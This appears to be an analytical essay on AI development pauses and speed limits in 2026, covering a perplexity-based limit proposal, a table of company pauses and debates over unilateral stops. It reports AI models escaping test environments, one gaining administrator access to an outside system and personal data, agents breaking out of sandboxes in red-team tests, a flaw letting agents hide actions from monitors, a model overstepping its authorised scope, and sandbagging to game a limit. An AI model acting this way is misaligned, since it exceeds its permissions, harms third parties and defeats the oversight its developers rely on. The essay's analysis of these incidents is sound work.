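Pachocki himself lists four problems. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also doesn't capture improvements made after the first stage of training, including step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering the score. Finally, some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can score below a certain floor. Nobody knows where that floor is, and as models approach it, smaller changes in the score will reflect larger gains in ability.

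The third problem is the most serious for a limit, and OpenAI's figures illustrate it. thezvi observes that the scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years later. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

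Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He analyzed how the scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, depended on their perplexity and release date. The scores came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Models improved by 6.9 points a year at the same perplexity, while the best downloadable models of any perplexity improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would continue under a limit (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

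At that rate, an ability that would otherwise arrive in 12 months would take about 23 months, with an interval of 16 to 34. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, if the estimate also holds for the leading companies' closed models. He is unsure that it does, especially if a limit left the later stages of training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve a model, because developers would then move money and staff to those methods and progress there might speed up.

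Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the measurement, since recent models train on more code and OpenAI measures perplexity on code. Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and other text, which makes the general relationship more believable, though it doesn't check OpenAI's figures.

Companies could also game the measure by making a model look worse at prediction than it is, as in sandbagging, to stay under a limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. A single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, even if it predicted everything else very well. An inspector would notice that, but might miss a subtler trick. To check a score properly, an outsider would need access to the model's probabilities, a secret test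 text, and confidence that the company had handed over its best model.

Other researchers doubted the measure itself. Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. Eliezer Yudkowsky said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. That makes any particular limit partly a guess, but it is also why Pachocki wants one in place before another unexpected ability appears.

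The largest gaps are in the agreement itself. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters, that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Pachocki also gave no number or date for the first limit. A company can support such a limit without giving anything up, so Sam Altman's enthusiastic endorsement is so far only weak evidence that OpenAI would stop when it reached one. Publishing the scores is stronger evidence of good faith, because competitors can use them.

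Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, responded to its rival OpenAI by reporting a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. He said this was roughly comparable to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make the comparison because OpenAI let it use the same test text and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. For other developers, Suleyman suggested new test texts and a measure that counts bytes instead of tokens. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, also welcomed the figures and hoped that other companies would publish theirs.

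Microsoft's reply shows that two companies can compare scores. Comparing scores helps them coordinate only if they then agree where to stop. Otherwise, by Armstrong and his co-authors' reasoning, knowing each other's scores can make a close race more dangerous.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared limit. Anthropic had not published comparable figures by early December, but its silence is hard to interpret because the company is in the quiet period after its stock market listing, which lasts until 14 December. thezvi notes that investors could ask why such an important number wasn't in the prospectus. Once the quiet period ends, Anthropic will have one fewer reason not to publish its scores or propose a measure it prefers.

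## When has a pause followed, and did anyone else stop?

During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or delayed some of their own work, citing safety or security, and the US government forced another stop. News reports tend to call all of these pauses, but a company can stop training a model, stop its staff from using it, or keep it from customers, and each step removes a different danger. For example, holding back a release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the prototype that attacked it had not been released.

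### The record for 2026

| When | Developer | What stopped | Stated reason | Length | What outsiders could confirm | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Hacking ability | About four months | The part after 7 April | OpenAI equalled its April score on a British test by May |
| 12–30 June | Anthropic | Customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US export controls | 18 days | Both dates | OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request |
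| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The attack, but not the pause | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and some hacking tests | Its models broke into outside systems | Several weeks | Very little | OpenAI made its own pause |
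| Disclosed by 15 September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security | Unclear | Very little | OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model reached the internet | 11 days | Some of the repairs | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its authorised scope in tests | Open-ended | Very little | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
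| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Better security and alignment, with no incident | At least six weeks | A delay, but not its dates | OpenAI proposed limits and announced no new pause |

Anthropic's hold on Mythos lasted longest. According to Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had withheld the model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can confirm only about half that period, because Anthropic did not announce the model until April.

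The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the only stop in the table that the developer did not choose. On the seventh day, the commentary *AI #173* put the chance that they would end by 1 July at slightly under half. It argued that Anthropic could not make the repair officials wanted, since a model that is good at writing secure code will also be good at finding holes in insecure code. The controls ended on 30 June, so either that argument was wrong or the government settled for less than it had demanded.

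OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for each attempt. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused for two weeks the runs that prepare its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

Anthropic's summer pause followed break-ins by its own models. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to the company's prospectus, four models got out of a test environment that an error had left connected to the internet. Their sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. One model, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed its settings and accessed someone's personal data. Anthropic then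 suspended some of its hacking tests and paused the training environments it considered riskier.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called such changes of pace a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls, in which case a pause would only postpone the next incident.

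Meta's case has the weakest evidence. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had mentioned delaying a Muse model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Technology companies often delay products, and Meta gave outsiders little information to distinguish this delay from an ordinary one.

### A letter from inside the companies

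In late July, more than 1,200 staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the acceleration he expected in AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

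It is hard to say how much the letter pressured the companies' leaders, because some of them signed it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists Amodei, several chief scientists and company co-founders as signatories. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

Critics accused the signatories of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and asked why an industry wanted Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief said all of these criticisms had merit. The last one applies mainly to the chief executives who signed, because they, unlike the researchers, have the power to halt a training run. They have to explain why it would be useless or harmful for their company to stop alone.

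Amodei gave his explanation on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps. Companies would give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The timing was awkward, but the release broke no promise, because Amodei had not offered to slow down alone.

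### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. For the 22 days before that, anyone relying on its public statements could reasonably have thought the pause was still in force. A rival trying to pause for exactly as long as OpenAI did would have paused for three weeks too long. Other companies can't match a pause if they don't know when it ends, which is the practical problem behind Adler's request.

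During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and reported finding no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

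One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. The Brotli project has since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders can therefore confirm that some of the security work happened, but they cannot confirm that training was interrupted. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The two groups said on 22 October that OpenAI had told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

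Other developers kept releasing models. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out on the third day of the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access, the day before the pause ended. But a release is poor evidence of what a company is training at the time, because most of the released model's training happened earlier. Anthropic or Google could have slowed their training during those 11 days without outsiders noticing.

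OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters wrote on 28 September, relaying a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had released the original Astra two days after rating its hacking ability Critical, so it stopped a release over a bad finding about propensity after going ahead despite a worse one about capability. One possible reason is that a company can block dangerous requests from customers, but this is little help against a model that oversteps while doing harmless work. The pause may be short in practice, as thezvi was already looking ahead to a version 6.2 by late October.

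### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay, and that "we undertook it proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones.

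The delay gives Anthropic time to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Before adopting major new training methods, it also plans to check whether they would make models harder to monitor.

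Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial". According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he reasons that only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. By those figures, the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

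Amodei still opposes a full stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. thezvi, who wants stricter limits, says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei thinks he would notice the danger in time. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound everyone, including China. If he wouldn't, fear of authoritarian states isn't his deciding reason for opposing a pause.

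The second measure applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. For 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

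A wait of this kind limits how often the loop can repeat. If each model does the research for the next one, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows between four and six. The wait slows a company very little at present, while models help its researchers only a little, but it would slow the company a great deal if models began to do most of the work. If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than its predecessor did, going without it for 14 days loses a little over two days of work, and going without it for 90 days loses 15. If a new model made research five times faster, the losses would be 11 days and 72 days.

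There is some evidence that the loop has started. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches, although Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence they had found most informative. As thezvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic described closing this loop as its core business plan and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. The 14-day wait therefore restrains something the company has told investors it depends on, which makes the gesture more meaningful and may also explain why Anthropic chose 14 days instead of 60.

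The essay outlines a law with five principles.

- Companies would assess the risks from alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test models and could block training, internal use or release.
- Embedded evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate.
- A waiting period would limit how quickly new models can help to build their successors.
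- Regulators would stop models that reach certain capability thresholds until safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply. This differs considerably from the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress six weeks earlier. According to Tech Trenches, that draft would have allowed a court to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead said within days that the company would revise the part about state laws, so the essay may reflect a real change of mind. Amodei did not name a bill or sponsor for the waiting period.

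### Can outsiders check the delay?

Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day wait has the same problem. Anthropic decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and the blog found nothing in the essay about anyone checking that Anthropic observes the wait or publishing a log of which jobs used the new model.

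The prospectus is the best evidence of a delay. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, and disclosed in it that the company had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that the company warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors. This is probably the delay described in the essay, in which case Anthropic did not invent it for the essay. Given the legal risk of a false prospectus, even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something.

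But the prospectus doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Training runs can start late because chips arrive late or code isn't ready, and a company could describe such a delay as a safety measure. In the October document, Anthropic gave the theft of model weights and intellectual property as its reason, and in the November document it added alignment. Protecting trade secrets is in any company's commercial interest, so a delay for that reason is weaker evidence of a sacrifice for the public.

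METR's researchers were still inside Anthropic when it filed the prospectus and may have been able to see the schedule, but their main published findings are about the speed of progress. Anthropic could publish a hash of its training plan in advance, as it did for the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. Outsiders could then confirm that the plan existed on that date, but not that the company meant to follow it.

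The stock market reaction doesn't clearly show how much the delays cost Anthropic. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but the company's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Investors had known about the pretraining delay since October, and MSCI, a major index provider, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged some funds to buy the shares, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

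Tech Trenches also argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits that this doesn't prove anyone timed them. The coincidence is weaker than it looks, because such events were frequent that autumn. Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. All but five days between 8 September and 3 December fell within two weeks of at least one of those events, so almost any essay published in that period would have seemed to fit the pattern.

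### OpenAI's statement of the same day

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and that for the first threshold this should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models.

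Amodei proposed limiting the speed of progress, whereas Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far it goes. They argued that humans could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said this position was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". An industry could adopt both limits, but in their statement Altman and Brockman specified no number, date or enforcement body for OpenAI's limit.

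OpenAI announced no new pause on the day its rival announced a delay. It said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and complained that it was making serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. The same lack of trust keeps both companies training in the two-company game. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have now acknowledged the competitive cost of slowing down.

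### Does stopping alone persuade anyone?

Amodei believes that one company's good practice can spread to others through what he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In his second essay, he writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

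Some practices have spread from one company to another. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and the White House accord encouraged similar steps, though thezvi reports that the companies are not giving evaluators all the access employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. Microsoft's reply to OpenAI's perplexity figures is another example. But a company can admit an evaluator or publish a score and keep training, while a pause gives its rivals an advantage for as long as it lasts. The spread of these practices is therefore weak evidence that a pause would spread.

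In April 2026 a contributor to the forum LessWrong posted a short story written as a news article, *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History [Fiction]*. In the story, Anthropic stops training new models indefinitely and explains only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate for models at this capability level". AI-related companies lose more than $800 billion in value in two days, Anthropic's stock market listing goes on hold, and five countries quickly issue a joint statement. The writer wanted to challenge the common assumption that a pause by one company would achieve nothing because less careful developers would carry on.

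One reader objected that a pause without shareable evidence would convince nobody, and that a company has already failed if journalists have to ask why it stopped. The reader compared such a pause to the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". The board produced no proof and had to take him back within days. The reader conceded that publishing the evidence might help others build the dangerous thing. The story's writer accepted much of this, and also agreed that the governments in the story reacted implausibly fast.

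Thomas Kwa, another commenter, described a pause that he thought could work. In his scenario, Anthropic's researchers first establish that three separate safety arguments have all failed, because the model can cause great harm, it is inclined to do so, and monitoring can't reliably catch it. The company has a two-month lead and spends the first month trying to repair the model, starting with the methods that need the fewest resources. When these fail, it learns privately that other developers have seen the same problem in their own models. UK AISI, METR and others review the evidence, and Anthropic presents it to its rivals. After these steps, Amodei brings Congress a draft policy and asks it to make every company pause. A week later, he takes the case to the United Nations. Kwa claimed only that sensible government action would then be "at least on the table".

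Another commenter worried that Kwa's plan relied on private contacts and suggested giving each chief executive a confidential button. Pressing it would mean that the executive was not worried enough to stop alone but would discuss a joint pause if a rival felt the same. The system would connect executives only if at least two pressed, so a worried company could find out whether a competitor shared its fears without admitting them first. However, someone could still press the button insincerely to learn what others were worried about.

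The real pauses in the autumn were a weak test of these predictions because they were much smaller than the fictional one, which had no end date. Anthropic delayed one stage of one model by six weeks and continued to sell its products. Its listing had gone ahead, and its share price rose. Evaluators had been inside the company beforehand, as Kwa recommended, but Anthropic did not ask them to certify that a model was too dangerous, and it denied that any incident had caused the delay. This gave a rival little reason to think its own next model was dangerous.

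OpenAI's September pause followed a specific event with a known cause, which was at least part of the evidence the objector asked for. No rival publicly matched that pause either. One company's faulty settings are weak evidence about another company's models, so competitors could tell themselves that their own systems were better protected. Kwa's version also included showing that several developers had the same problem, which nobody did publicly.

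OpenAI's pause may have had a delayed effect. Anthropic disclosed its own delay less than four weeks after OpenAI resumed, and it may have learned from OpenAI's troubles. But Anthropic gave a different reason for the delay, and both companies had already had their own incidents.

### What came before each pause

Stronger evidence of a dangerous capability did not reliably lead to longer stops. OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra when it could not rule out a Critical rating, then released the model with safeguards after it had firm evidence. That can be reasonable, since safeguards had improved in the meantime, but it means the rating alone did not determine whether OpenAI stopped.

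Training stopped more often after agents had reached systems they were not supposed to touch. OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's summer pause all followed such events. A pause doesn't seem to have required serious harm, because the September escape gave the model only limited internet access. But a warning was not enough. OpenAI resumed the hacking tests in early July, two days after discovering that something had taken control of its package server, and the Hugging Face attack followed.

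A developer did not need a large lead to pause, either. Amodei says American developers are only a few months apart, and Anthropic no longer promises in its safety framework to pause in a race that close, yet it delayed training. Under the racing models, a leader would still give up only as much of its lead as it could without losing its position. The known training pauses fit that prediction, since all were shorter than a few months and so none obviously made a company lose its position.

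Government pressure had the fastest effect. The June order came three days after Fable's release. The effect of staff pressure is harder to separate from that of the incidents. The July letter appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so employees and executives were reacting to the same news. Anthropic had disclosed its November delay by 26 October, before the Democrats won Congress, METR published its findings or Axios quoted frightened employees. Those events may have influenced how Amodei presented the delay, but they can't have caused the original decision.

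The pattern linking training pauses to escapes is based on four cases from two companies, and three of them fit. If escapes came before only half of all training pauses, at least three of four cases would still fit about 31% of the time by chance. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for the pattern, because it treats the cases as independent, and the two companies watched each other all summer. The cases also exclude any pause that a developer kept quiet. The table contains no pause by Google, xAI or a Chinese developer. They may have had no comparable incidents, had them and carried on, or stopped without telling anyone.
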